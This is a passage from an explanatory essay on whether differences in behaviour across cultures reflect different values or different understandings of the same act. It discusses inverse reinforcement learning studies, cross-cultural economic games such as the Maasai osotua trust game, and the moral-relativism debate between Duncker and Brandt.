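3. They raised the reward for situations that the humans reached more often, and lowered it for those that the simulated chef reached more often.

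In symbols, the adjustment for each situation is proportional to

(how often people reach it) − (how often the simulated chef reaches it)

Once the two frequencies match, there is nothing left to adjust, and the players' behaviour scores well under the network's rewards. Oliveira and colleagues did this separately for the Latino and White participants. For comparison, they trained one simulated chef only on the stretches that ended at the bridge and another only on those that ended at the pot.

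They summarised each result with a "sharing ratio", the average reward along a path that ends in sharing divided by the average reward along a path that ends in cooking. The ratio was higher for the Latino participants than for the White participants, and both fell between the ratios of the two artificial chefs. Particular rewards also differed. With the reward for having onions in one's own pot set to 1, the reward for the other chef having an onion was 0.27 in the Latino reward function and 0.08 in the White one.

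The researchers then applied both reward functions to six new kitchens, where helping took more or less effort than before. The Latino sharing ratio was higher in every kitchen. These tests used only simulated chefs, so they show how the two reward functions differ but not how people would behave in those kitchens.

### The case for altruism

Oliveira and colleagues interpret the gap as a difference in altruism, which they define as acting to benefit others even to one's own detriment. They have some good reasons for this. All participants lived in the same country, went through the same tutorials and had to show they could move, cook and deliver before they began. Anyone who passed an onion gave up time and gained no points. The other chef was plainly at a disadvantage, so participants could easily see who needed help. The researchers had also predicted which group would share more.

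The Latino group also had a higher proportion of men (48 percent, compared with 22 percent of the White group). Men shared more than women, so this imbalance would have widened the gap. The researchers took gender, age and political views into account and report that Latino participants still shared significantly more.

The argument also assumes that passing an onion meant the same to both groups. Passing an onion serves as an anchor, in the sense used for the gift. The assumption is more plausible here than it would be for gifts in A and B, because the game was new to everyone and had no local customs. But people often bring customs into new situations.

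### What else passing an onion could mean

A player who passes an onion may be answering a request. The program on the right called for help whenever it walked past the bridge empty-handed, so players usually had a request to respond to. Two people might care equally about a stranger's score but differ in how rude they think it is to ignore someone who asks. They might also understand the exclamation mark differently, one as a plea from a struggling person and the other as an automatic signal.

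The fitted reward functions cannot separate these possibilities, because none of the 18 numbers records whether the other chef has called. A player who wants to help and a player who dislikes refusing requests both put onions on the bridge, so both raise the fitted reward for an onion there. The researchers could find out more by having the program walk past silently in half the games. If the gap between the groups disappeared in the silent games, it would have more to do with requests than with a general wish to help.

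Some players may also have thought that passing onions was part of playing properly. A player who noticed that the bridge has no other use might conclude that good players use it. Another might conclude from the two separate scores that the game was a race. Keeping the onions would not make that player selfish, just as a generous person can play chess to win.

Oliveira and colleagues paid people for taking part, however many soups they made, so points mattered only as much as players cared about them. The figures of 0.27 and 0.08 are the value of the other chef's onion relative to the player's own. They could equally mean that the other chef's onion was worth 1 to both groups, while an onion in their own pot was worth 3.7 to Latino players and 12.5 to White players. The groups would then care equally about the other chef, but White players would be keener to score, which is a difference in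 values but not in altruism. The researchers acknowledge that paying people for each soup might have changed the gap.

Repayment cannot explain what happened in round 1, because nobody had yet received any help. Some players may have hoped for a favour in return, which would make their sharing a means to something else, but the researchers did not ask about beliefs or intentions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a small constructed example, that a program which learns from people's judgements can go badly wrong if it treats them as showing what people want for its own sake when they reflect what a situation leads to. A program that made this mistake with the onions might keep putting them on the bridge when nobody was there to collect them.

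### What a helpful partner changed

Participants whose partner helped them in round 2 passed about twice as many onions per soup in round 3 as they had in round 1. Those whose partner did not help shared about as much as before. Both groups had spent a round on the difficult side, so the long walk alone did not make people more generous. The researchers assigned partners at random, so the help itself probably caused the change.

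Some participants may have shared more because they thought they were still playing with the same person and wanted to repay a favour. Others may have learned from their partner what the bridge was for, or that players were expected to share. It is less likely that a single minute of play greatly changed how much they cared about strangers in general. That minute roughly doubled their sharing, while the Latino participants' initial rate was only about 1.7 times that of the White participants. Something other than a lasting difference in altruism can therefore have an effect at least as large as the gap between the groups.

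In round 3 the difference between Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant, as one would expect if the groups began with different ideas about how to play and then learned from the same experiences. But this is weak evidence, because a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, especially after half of the players have been helped and half have not. A stronger test would be to ask players after round 1 whether they thought they were competing and what they thought the exclamation mark meant.

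### From onions to money

Oliveira and colleagues then tested whether the two reward functions would produce different behaviour in a task unrelated to cooking. A program begins with 5 units of money and another agent begins with 2. Both must pay expenses of 1 or 2 units at every step. Occasionally the program receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the other agent receives only 2. At each of 100 steps, the program either keeps its money or donates one unit.

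The researchers linked the two tasks by hand so that the program could apply what it had learned about onions. They converted "the other chef has an onion" into "the other agent has money", and "there are onions in my pot" into "I have money". At each step the program received a reward of 1 if it had any money left, plus 0.27 or 0.08 if the other agent did. It received a penalty of 1 whenever its own money ran out.

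The program with the Latino reward function donated more often. This is not surprising, because the programs differed only in their reward for the other agent having money, and a reward of 0.27 gives a stronger incentive to donate than a reward of 0.08. The result shows that a reward function can carry a difference from one task to another once someone has decided which parts of the tasks correspond. The experiment did not test whether people show the same difference, since no human participants played the donation game.

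The correspondence between the two games assumes that helping means the same thing in both. Players may see passing an onion to another chef as teamwork and giving money to a stranger as charity, and someone who values teamwork may be no more charitable than anyone else. Oliveira and colleagues recommend having people play the donation game, and note that players' behaviour in one economic game changed when experimenters presented it as a local form of gift-giving. If Latino participants also donated more, this would support the idea of a general difference in altruism. The evidence would be stronger if the other player never asked for help, because otherwise a difference in how people respond to requests could affect the results of both games.

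### An earlier attempt with bargaining

Nouri, Georgila and Traum (2014) had already used inverse reinforcement learning to compare cultures in *Culture-specific models of negotiation for virtual characters*. They applied it to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $100 and, if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The researchers assumed that players care to different degrees about their own gain, the other player's gain, the ratio between the two gains, and the smaller gain.

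They first set these weights by hand, using the scores that the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede gave to national cultures. This sometimes worked badly. Their Israeli characters offered about $22 on average, while Israeli players in published experiments offered about $42. They then learned weights for the United States, Japan, Israel and Yugoslavia. They had no recordings of individual games, so they simulated players whose offers and refusals matched the percentages in a 1991 study.

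Nouri and colleagues recognised that different conventions, rather than different goals, might explain the results. People in Britain and the United States drive on different sides of the road, though they all want to avoid a crash. Similarly, proposers who want only money should offer more where others usually reject low offers. To test this explanation, they trained programs that cared only about money against each country's simulated players. In all four countries and both roles, these programs matched the data less well than programs with learned weights.

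This is evidence against the simplest explanation in terms of convention, although the learned models also had many more numbers to adjust. The weights were also not always clearly specific to one country, since the program that learned from Japanese proposers matched the American offers better than the program that learned from Americans. The test also covers only players' expectations of one another. If a low offer is an insult in one country and an ordinary opening bid in another, the model would still record this as a difference in concern for fairness.

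### Inferring the construal and the reward together

A researcher can try to infer how people understand a task instead of assuming that everyone understands it the same way. Rawat and Rust trace this idea in cognitive science to Baker and colleagues (2009), who described interpreting an action as planning in reverse. An onlooker sees an action and considers which beliefs and desires would have led someone to plan it.

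Rane and colleagues apply this to Alice, who prefers the bakery but may not know that she can reach it through an unlocked building. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she knows what every move leads to and infers only her rewards. Their method considers every combination of rewards and construal, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each one is after seeing her path:

P(rewards, construal | path) = P(path | rewards, construal) × P(rewards, construal) / P(path)

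The first term on the right is the probability that someone with those rewards and that construal would take the path. The second is the probability the observer gave that combination before seeing the path. Dividing by P(path) makes the probabilities of all the combinations add up to 1.

Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that Alice walks through three neighbourhoods. In the first, she can reach the bakery by the street, and she goes there. In the other two, she can reach it only through an unlocked building, and she goes to the fast-food chain instead. The observer first treats four combinations as equally likely, and assumes that people do what a combination predicts nine times out of ten.

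| Does Alice notice the doors? | What does she prefer? | Predicted choices | Probability of what she did | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Bakery | Bakery, bakery, bakery | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 1% |
| Yes | Chain | Chain, chain, chain | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 9% |
| No | Bakery | Bakery, chain, chain | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 81% |
| No | Chain | Chain, chain, chain | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 9% |

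The observer concludes that there is an 82 percent probability that Alice prefers the bakery. An observer who assumed that Alice noticed the doors would compare only the first two rows and conclude that there is a 90 percent probability that Alice prefers the chain.

The observer's initial assumptions still matter. If she had thought that only one person in a hundred overlooks such doors, she would put the probability that Alice prefers the bakery at 17 percent. But further evidence can correct this, and the probability would rise to 88 percent if Alice made the same choices on two more trips through the three neighbourhoods. Observing more choices could not separate the relabelled readings of debt in B, because those readings always predict the same choices.

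Most of the information comes from the first neighbourhood, where Alice can reach both destinations however she understands the doors, so her choice does not depend on whether she notices them. Without it, the observer would see only two visits to the chain. The last three combinations in the table would then be equally likely, at about a third each, and the observer could not tell what Alice prefers.

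The gift case includes no situation like the first neighbourhood, so applying Bayes' rule doesn't change the probabilities the observer first gave the three readings. To learn more, she would need such a situation, for example an anonymous gift that creates no debt in either place.

### What the error bound and the mazes show

Rane and colleagues' limit on the loss from ignoring construals uses the mismatch at its worst point. They calculate the mismatch by adding up the differences between the real and the expected probability of each possible next situation. If Alice pushes an unlocked door that she has overlooked, she will certainly end up inside, but she thinks she will certainly remain outside. The probabilities of being inside and outside each differ by 1, so overlooking one door is enough to bring the mismatch to its maximum of 2.

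With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula then allows a loss of up to 180 times the largest reward, but the real loss cannot exceed 20 times that reward. Someone who received the largest reward at every step would collect ten times that amount in total, and someone who received the largest penalty at every step would lose the same total. For people who plan far ahead, the formula is informative only when the mismatch is small. An upper limit also cannot show that any loss occurs, so the researchers turned to simulated mazes.

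Each maze had a pink goal and a yellow goal, and the shortcuts were small notches in the blocks. The researchers simulated four walkers, who differed in whether they noticed the notches and which goal they preferred. The program that inferred only rewards did as well as the joint program when the walker noticed the notches. But when the walker preferred pink and overlooked the notches, the rewards-only program wrongly inferred a preference for yellow.

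### How people judged the same walks

Rane and colleagues then showed the same walks to 100 people and asked, for each one, whether the walker realised it was possible to go through the notches and whether the walker preferred pink to yellow. In the three easier cases, 98 or 99 percent identified the preferred goal correctly. In the hard case 70 percent did, and the other 30 percent gave the same answer as the program that considered only rewards.

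The participants' answers had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint program's output and 0.757 with the reward-only program's. With only four scenarios, though, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.970 runs from about 0.13 to almost 1, so the correlations alone do not show which program is closer to human judgement. The hard case is better evidence, because most participants and the reward-only program reached opposite conclusions.

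Rane and colleagues told the participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, and that a walker would always choose the preferred goal if it seemed accessible. These are the main assumptions of the joint program, so the experiment shows that most people can reason with them, but not that they would think of them unprompted when watching strangers in the street.

They give everyday cases where the same reasoning would help. If people do not apply for financial support because they have never heard of it, an official should not conclude that they don't want it. The official can check by telling them about it and seeing whether they apply. It is harder to investigate what a gift counts as in B, because people there are not overlooking something that people in A can see. Both communities may understand the gift correctly by their own rules.

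The researchers supplied only two possible construals, both written by hand. They say such a simple model would clearly be insufficient outside the laboratory. If the true explanation is missing from the list, the program will still divide all the probability among the explanations it has. Suppose Alice avoids the bakery in the courtyard because she owes money to a neighbour there. The program would compare only two explanations, that she missed the door or that she preferred fast food, and could assign a very high probability to one of them.

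### Drivers who overlook ice

Later work models what people notice in more detail. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study drivers who pay attention to some hazards and ignore others. They suggest that someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may watch for ice more than someone from southern California. An observer who saw the Californian drive straight over an icy patch might wrongly conclude that he enjoys taking risks.

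In their model, a driver chooses which objects to think about by weighing how useful they are for planning against the mental effort of keeping track of them. Habits can shift this choice, and the program estimates them from the driving. In a test on 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple grid world, the program recovered habits of noticing ice and traffic cones well, but did less well with parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers had a strong reason to watch for one whatever their habits. An observer therefore learns little about what people tend to notice from situations where everyone has to pay attention.

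Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether a program could explain a driver who overlooked ice by supposing that he liked driving on it. They added a reward for crossing ice and let the program adjust it, along with the driver's randomness and patience. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but even the best imitation mostly crossed the first and sometimes never reached its destination. So a difference in what people notice can affect their behaviour in ways that a simple difference in rewards does not reproduce. A program with more freedom to assign rewards would have come closer.

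The researchers then used traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, with 215 simulated drivers. The program could estimate a driver's habits from about 12 minutes of driving. But the researchers gave it the drivers' rewards, whereas Oliveira and colleagues had tried to infer rewards. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work, and have not yet tested the method on human drivers.

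### Sharing a burrito

The model closest to the gift case deals with relationships. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, point out that the same act can mean different things between friends and between colleagues. If two friends take bites from one burrito, nobody thinks much of it. If two people who have just met do the same, an onlooker will look for an explanation. In their model, a pair considers how much they want something, how much effort it takes and how uncomfortable it is:

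value of an action = reward − effort − discomfort

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^k

Here risk measures how far an action exposes people to each other, intimacy runs from 0 for a formal relationship to 1 for a very close one, and k controls how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort. Suppose the burrito is worth 3 to a pair, biting from it has a risk of 4, fetching a knife takes an effort of 1 and k is 1. For friends with an intimacy of 0.9, sharing bites is worth 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 and cutting the burrito is worth 3 − 1 = 2, so they share bites. For colleagues with an intimacy of 0.2, sharing bites is worth 3 − 3.2 = −0.2 and cutting is still worth 2, so they fetch the knife. If the colleagues share bites anyway, perhaps they are very hungry, or the nearest knife is far away.

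Chen and colleagues tested this reasoning in six experiments with 1,554 participants, who read short stories set in the United States. When participants knew the relationship, they treated sharing as stronger evidence of hunger in formal relationships than in close ones. When they knew how hungry the pair were, they took sharing bites as evidence that the pair were close, but as weaker evidence if the pair badly wanted the food or would have had trouble getting a knife. The model's predictions correlated with the participants' average changes of opinion at about 0.99 in each set of experiments. A version of the model that left out discomfort could not explain why relationships mattered.

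The model also predicted judgements about other kinds of closeness, including sharing a sleeping bag, lending someone a sweaty towel and comparing salaries. It did almost as well when the researchers fitted its weights only to the food stories as when they fitted them to these other acts directly. Instead of listing every option by hand, as Rane and colleagues had done, they used a language model to propose what else each pair might have done and to estimate the reward, effort and risk of each action.

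This is an advance towards inferring social meaning, because the model includes more than what people notice or where they can walk. But participants always knew either the relationship or how much the pair wanted something, so they never had to infer both. The characters were fictional, so the experiments show that the model matches onlookers' judgements but don't test whether those judgements would be right about real people.

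The model also assumes that people agree on which acts are intimate, but communities may differ on this. If colleagues in B routinely eat from the same dish, an observer who used American estimates of risk would conclude that they were close friends or unusually hungry. She could correct the estimates by watching what people in B are willing to share when they have just met, but she would first need a way to recognise strangers that did not depend on how they eat together.

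## Whether the same action means different things in different communities

The cooking-game study assumed that passing an onion was the same act for everyone. Economic games help to test assumptions of this kind, because an experimenter can offer people in different places the same choices for the same amounts of money. Four games are common:

- In the *ultimatum game*, which Nouri and colleagues modelled, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and a refusal leaves both with nothing.
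- In the *dictator game*, the other player cannot refuse and simply receives whatever the first player gives.
- In the *trust game*, a sender gives some money to a receiver. The experimenter triples it, and the receiver returns as much or as little as he likes.
- In the *public goods game*, members of a group pay into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund and divides it equally among them, whatever each paid in. With four players and a doubled fund, someone who pays in 10 gets 5 back and gives each of the others 5.

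### Fifteen societies play the same games

In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) compared 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, including foragers, nomadic herders and small farmers. They recorded 564 ultimatum games between anonymous players, usually for stakes of at least a day's wages.

University students usually offer 40 to 45 percent on average. In the small-scale societies, average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money, among the Machiguenga of Peru and the Quichua of Ecuador, to 58 percent, among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Tsimane responders in Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, although nearly half were for 30 percent or less, while Hadza responders in Tanzania refused 13 of 55.

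Differences in procedure probably do not explain this spread. Joseph Henrich used the same procedure with the Machiguenga, who offered 26 percent on average, and with students in Los Angeles, who offered 48 percent. Tougher responders do not fully explain the spread either. In Ecuador, Achuar and Quichua players played one another in random pairs, so proposers from both peoples had the same chance of a refusal. The Achuar offered 43 percent on average and the Quichua 25 percent, though they may have had different beliefs about what responders would accept.

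Average offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets, and where making a living depended more on cooperation outside the family. Together, the researchers' rankings of societies on these two measures accounted for 47 percent of the variation in average offers, but the correlation does not show why offers differed. Henrich and colleagues suggest that growing up in a particular society may make someone more generous or fair-minded in general, which would be a difference in value. Alternatively, players may relate the game to a familiar situation and do what is proper there, which would be a difference in meaning.

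### Generous offers that people refused

Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders refused 18 of 55 offers. They refused offers of more than half the money about as often as offers of less than half. Someone who wanted only money would have accepted both kinds of offer.

Henrich and colleagues link these refusals to local gift customs. In Au and Gnau villages, as in much of Melanesia, accepting even an unrequested gift creates a strong obligation to repay it. The giver may demand repayment at an awkward time or in an unwelcome form, such as a political alliance. Unpaid debts also lower a person's status, so people often turn down very large gifts. These customs are a real-world counterpart of the rule in the debt-in-B reading.

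The researchers measured the offers and refusals, but they inferred the reason from what ethnographers knew about the region, and nobody interviewed the Au and Gnau players afterwards. The explanation also fits generous offers better than stingy ones. Since players did not know their partners, no proposer could have come to collect a debt. Perhaps players followed a habit from daily life, or doubted that their choices would stay secret. Henrich and colleagues say only that players may have acquired "values, preferences, or expectations" from gift customs, so even if the parallel with gifts is right, the difference could be one of values or of meaning.

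Their explanation of behaviour among the Aché of Paraguay has a different weakness. Aché hunters share meat widely, and 79 percent of Aché proposers offered 40 or 50 percent. The researchers suggest that these proposers may have felt they were dividing meat. But the experimenter had explained the game by comparing it to the way the Aché share the fat of animals they hunt, so he may have given them that idea.

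### The harambee game

Twenty-four men from the Orma, who herd livestock in Kenya, played a public goods game with the anthropologist Jean Ensminger. They immediately likened it to *harambee*, a collection that households contribute to when their community wants something like a school or a road, and named it "the harambee game". On average they contributed 58 percent of their money, which is within the usual range for students.

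In a real harambee, the Orma expect richer households to give more. Richer men also gave more in the game. On average, men who were one standard deviation wealthier contributed over half a standard deviation more. But wealth did not predict offers in the ultimatum game, which the Orma did not compare to harambee. If richer men were simply more generous, we would expect them to give more in both games. The results suggest that players applied the harambee rule only in the game they thought resembled harambee.

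This evidence is suggestive, but it could be a coincidence. Henrich and colleagues looked for an effect of wealth in 12 sets of results from different societies and games, and found one only here. If wealth never mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance of at least one test passing the usual 5 percent threshold. The match with the real harambee rule makes a coincidence less likely, but 24 players are too few to exclude it.

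If games measured a general willingness to help, people who are generous in games should also be generous in daily life. *Cooperation in Context* (Gerkey 2013) describes two studies that found no significant correlation between players' choices and what they did outside the game, such as sharing food or contributing to community projects. Other researchers did find correlations when they designed games that more closely resembled the real situations they were studying, as one would expect if people respond to what a game reminds them of.

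There is also some evidence for general values. Across the six societies where people played both games, those with higher ultimatum offers tended to contribute more to public goods. The correlation was 0.79, but with only six societies it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

### Describing one game in two ways

The Orma and the Hadza differ in upbringing, livelihood and probably values, which complicates comparisons between them. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly dividing one community in two and describing the same game differently to each half. Both halves should have similar values on average, so if they play differently, the description is probably the cause. Economists call this a framing effect.

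The anthropologist Lee Cronk used a version of this design with Maasai men in Kenya. He first interviewed ten men about *osotua*, which literally means "umbilical cord" and also refers to a lasting bond between people who help each other in need. Osotua partners ask only for what they need, and give what the other needs if they can. They do not keep accounts, and gifts may go mostly one way for years. The men distinguished these gifts from those that create a debt, or *sile*, and thought it improper to speak of "paying" an osotua partner. Even within one community, handing over an animal can create either a debt or a different kind of obligation.

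In Cronk (2007), *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, 100 men played 50 trust games. Each man began with 100 Kenyan shillings, about a day's wage. In half the games, both players heard one extra sentence: "This is an osotua game."

| | Ordinary game | Osotua game | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of his money the sender gave | 38.0% | 30.8% | 0.35 |
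| Amount the sender expected back | 89.6 shillings | 64.0 shillings | 0.46 |
| Share of his money the receiver returned | 32.5% | 25.5% | 0.51 |

Cronk argues that the word "osotua" made men think about need instead of investment, though an economist might conclude from these averages that it made them less trusting. In ordinary games, senders who gave more expected to get more back, as investors would (a correlation of 0.61). In osotua games this link was weaker (0.27), and receivers returned a larger share to senders who had given less (−0.42), as though a small gift were a sign of need. Receivers in ordinary games showed almost no such tendency (−0.04).

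The evidence for this interpretation is not strong. A standard test of the difference between −0.42 and −0.04, with 25 games of each kind, gives a p-value of about 0.17. The differences in the averages are also uncertain. Cronk's one-sided tests, which count only differences in one direction, give p-values of about 0.1 for what senders gave and 0.04 to 0.05 for what receivers returned. Two-sided tests would roughly double these p-values.

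He also assigned the men to games by order of arrival rather than at random. Each day the first 25 played the ordinary game and the next 25 played the osotua game. The two groups had similar ages and numbers of wives, but early arrivals may have differed in other ways, such as how badly they needed the money.

Carolyn Lesorogol (2007) ran dictator games among the Samburu of Kenya. According to Gerkey, she presented some of the games as decisions about sharing food instead of money. Players in these games closely followed Samburu norms for sharing food, whereas gifts in the ordinary version varied more from person to person. This may be because players in the ordinary version had to decide for themselves what kind of situation they were in.

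Archambault, Kalenscher and De Laat (2019) found that Maasai players' generosity in dictator games depended on both the resource they were sharing and their social distance from the recipient. Their experiment is less useful for isolating meaning, because players may also want to keep some resources more than others.

### State farms and reindeer herders

Gerkey ran a public goods game in two villages in Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, where people fish for salmon and herd reindeer, and varied only the names used in it. Seventy volunteers each received 200 rubles, about $8 or half a day's wage, and played one round in groups of four. Twenty-three paid into a "group fund". Twenty-two played "the sovkhoz game", named after Soviet state farms, and paid into a "sovkhoz fund". Twenty-five played "the obshchina game", named after the newer collectives through which many indigenous people fish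 and herd.

He expected the names to remind people of working together and so raise contributions. Instead, contributions averaged 97.4 percent in the ordinary game, 87.5 percent in the sovkhoz game and 83.2 percent in the obshchina game. However, all but two players in the ordinary game gave everything they had, so a name could hardly have increased contributions.

The ordinary game also always came first, and the other players watched a film while they waited. A long wait could have affected how they played. In a comment on the article, the economist Abigail Barr adds that the samples were very small and that less cooperative villagers may have stayed away.

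Interviews after the games showed that players and economists may understand the same choice differently. Economists usually call someone who keeps money back a free rider, but many villagers assumed such a person was in need. A former schoolteacher, Irina, told Gerkey about a woman who had kept 100 rubles to buy milk powder for her child. Some players also said that the 200 rubles were not really theirs because they had not earned them, although the instructions said otherwise. Giving away money they saw this way may show less generosity than giving away wages.

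*Indirect Reciprocity, Resource Sharing, and Environmental Risk* (Howe, Murphy and colleagues, 2016) provides some support for what the villagers said about need. The researchers added a risk of individual misfortune to a public goods game in rural Kamchatka and let players share voluntarily. The results were consistent with a local norm of helping the needy. But the experiment tested risk and sharing, so it does not show whether the effect of the names would appear again.

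Names affect how people play elsewhere too. Henrich and colleagues describe experiments by Ross and Ward (1996) and by Pillutla and Chen (1999) that presented the same public goods game either as a joint investment, the "Wall Street game", or as a contribution to a social event, the "community game". Players gave significantly less to the investment, although the payoffs were the same. Gerkey cites Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) as further evidence that the way experimenters present a game affects cooperation, and Cronk and Wasielewski (2008), who found a framing effect even with an unfamiliar social norm.

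### Whether the description changes something else

A game's description might change how people play without changing what giving or keeping money means to them. Someone who hears "Wall Street" may expect the others to keep their money, and keep his own to avoid being the only one who gives. The Maasai senders could have reasoned this way, since they expected less back in osotua games.

The Maasai receivers are better evidence because they moved last. They knew what the sender had given and didn't need to predict what their partners would do, yet they returned a smaller share in osotua games. The same argument applies to the Samburu dictator games, where the recipient has no decision to make. Players may still have worried about what the experimenter or their neighbours would think. In Kamchatka, one woman said players would discuss their contributions afterwards whatever the experimenter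 promised.

Gerkey also asked players how much they expected the average person to contribute. After adjusting for their answers, people still gave about 12 percentage points less in the games named after collectives. This counts against expectations being the only explanation, although a single question measures them roughly. Players in the named games also seemed to match their contributions more closely to their expectations (p = 0.066). The names may have made people more cautious about giving more than others did.

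None of these experiments rules out that a description brings different values to mind. The word "osotua" might remind a man how much he admires restraint, so he gives it more weight during the game. He would then give less even if his understanding of giving hadn't changed. To exclude this, a researcher would need to measure separately what players think an act means and how much they care about it.

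*Using social norms to explain giving behavior* comes closer to doing so. Its participants played dictator games in which the recipient was either an anonymous student or a charity. They also played a coordination game, in which people typically earn money by matching others' judgements of how appropriate an action is. A simple model of such choices is

value of a gift = value of the money kept + w × how appropriate the gift seems

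where w is the weight a person gives to doing what others approve of. Participants gave different amounts to the two recipients, and they also perceived different norms for the two cases. After allowing for each person's beliefs about the norm, the researchers found no difference in w. This is the pattern one would expect if the situation changed what a gift of a given size counted as, while people's concern for acting properly stayed the same. But the experiment changed who received the money as well as how players saw the gift, and people may care more about a charity than about a student.

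### Giving the same cue to two communities

Experiments within one community show that the description of a game can change how people play it, but not that two communities understand an undescribed game differently. Researchers can get better evidence on that by changing the description in the same way in both communities and comparing the effects.

Henrich and colleagues report two examples. Kachelmeier and Shehata (1997) found that students from mainland China cooperated much more when they were less anonymous, while Canadian students did not. Hayashi and colleagues (1999) found that certain descriptions strongly affected cooperation among Japanese students but not among Americans. In *Social Preferences and Fairness Norms as Informal Institutions*, researchers varied the dictator's status relative to the other players in a university laboratory and in Kenyan villages. Status affected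 giving, but the relative importance of earned and unearned status differed between cultures.

An observer who assumed that a cue means the same thing everywhere could easily misinterpret these results, but a difference in values could also explain them. Chinese students may understand being watched the same way Canadians do but care more about other people's opinions. Villagers and students may agree on who earned a higher position but disagree about how much that person deserves.

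Changing a game's description shifts behavior by less than the largest gaps between societies. The osotua sentence lowered average gifts by about 7 percentage points, and the names in Kamchatka lowered contributions by 10 to 14, while average ultimatum offers differed by more than 30 points between the Quichua and the people of Lamalera. This comparison is rough because the games are different. It also does not show that values explain the rest of the gap, since one sentence probably changes how someone understands a game much less than a lifetime of local custom does. But if one sentence can shift giving by 7 points within a community, an observer who finds a gap of that size between two communities cannot safely attribute it to their values.

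## Whether disagreement remains when people understand an act alike

The experiments with renamed games suggest that people may choose differently because they understand a choice differently, but they do not show what would happen if two communities understood an act exactly alike. If the communities then always judged the act the same way, an observer would have good reason to assume shared values, as Davidson did, and to attribute every moral disagreement to a difference in understanding. If they still sometimes disagreed, they would differ in what they value.

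### The same act in a different situation

The psychologist Karl Duncker argued in "Ethical Relativity?" (1939) that values may differ much less than they seem to. He belonged to the Gestalt school, which held that people perceive things as parts of a whole rather than one by one. According to Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, Duncker asked whether a practice that one group approves of and another condemns has the same meaning for both.

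Duncker's example is lending money at interest, which people in biblical times condemned as the sin of usury and most people today accept. Borrowers in biblical times were generally in desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was profiting from their hardship. Under capitalism, borrowers use loans to make a profit, and interest gives the lender a share of it. Duncker concluded that the example contains "not two different ethical valuations of usury, but two different meanings of money-lending". Many people who see nothing wrong with a business loan still condemn lenders who charge desperate people high rates, as one would expect if he was right.

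The social psychologist Solomon Asch argued in *Social Psychology* (1952) that how people value an act depends on what it means to them, and that its meaning depends on the context in which they see it. Anyone who claims that values differ fundamentally must therefore show that people can make opposed judgements of "the identical situation".

In the earlier notation for relabelled readings, Duncker holds that communities differ in m, the rule that gives actions their meaning, but share u, the rule that gives meanings their value. Relabelling can make many disagreements fit this pattern, so an observer needs evidence of what an act means to people beyond their approval or disapproval of it.

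Duncker's "meaning" was also broader than "construal" as used here. It covered every relevant feature of the situation as the person sees it, including their beliefs about facts. Ragsdale applies the idea to abortion, where people's judgements often depend on whether they believe a fetus is fully human.

Ragsdale tested Duncker's idea by asking people to rank values such as equality and to explain what each one meant to them. People who ranked a value differently tended to explain it differently too. This supports Duncker if people's understanding of a value came before their ranking of it. But someone might describe equality as forcing everyone to be the same because she already dislikes it.

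### Brandt and the Hopi

The American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a case that Duncker's theory could not explain. In *Ethical Relativism*, Brandt (1967) calls a disagreement "fundamental" if it would survive even if people agreed completely about the properties of what they are judging. Suppose one group approves of children killing their parents at a certain age because it believes this is necessary for the parents' welfare in the afterlife. Another group has no such belief and is horrified. The disagreement is not fundamental, because both groups may think that children should do whatever is best for their parents in the long run.

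Brandt thought that most anthropologists had recorded too little about people's beliefs to settle such questions, so he studied the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest, himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, one notable difference he reported in *Hopi Ethics* (1954) was in attitudes to animal suffering. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. One person he interviewed told him, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this."

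Brandt looked for a belief that would explain why nobody objected. The Hopi he spoke to did not think that animals could not feel pain, or that they were rewarded in an afterlife for their suffering. He found no other belief that explained the difference, and concluded that groups "sometimes make divergent appraisals when they have identical beliefs about the objects".

This is evidence against Duncker's theory, but Brandt had mainly ruled out differences in belief. Two people may agree that a bird is in pain and still understand differently what a child is doing to it. A critic could also ask whether the adults were judging rough treatment of birds in general or only by children, since someone who does not object when a child is rough with a bird might object if an adult did the same.

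A defender of Duncker could reply that the Hopi condemned cruelty but did not see this game as cruel. Brandt himself later wrote that social scientists had come to believe that people everywhere disapprove of cruelty. But "cruel" is what philosophers call a thick term, one that both describes an act and condemns it. Saying that the Hopi did not see the game as cruel may therefore only repeat that they did not condemn it.

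An observer can avoid this by counting something as a difference in meaning only if she can describe it without words of approval or disapproval. "They think the bird enjoys the game" and "They think that accepting a gift creates a debt" pass this test, but "They do not think it cruel" does not. Brandt found no difference of this kind in beliefs about the birds.

### Whether anyone can show that an act means the same

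The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams used Duncker's idea to criticise Brandt in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that every institution, remark and action has a meaning peculiar to its culture, so an observer cannot be certain that people from different cultures who seem to disagree are talking about the same thing. She thought this might be an impossible problem for anyone who claims to have found a disagreement that no argument could resolve.

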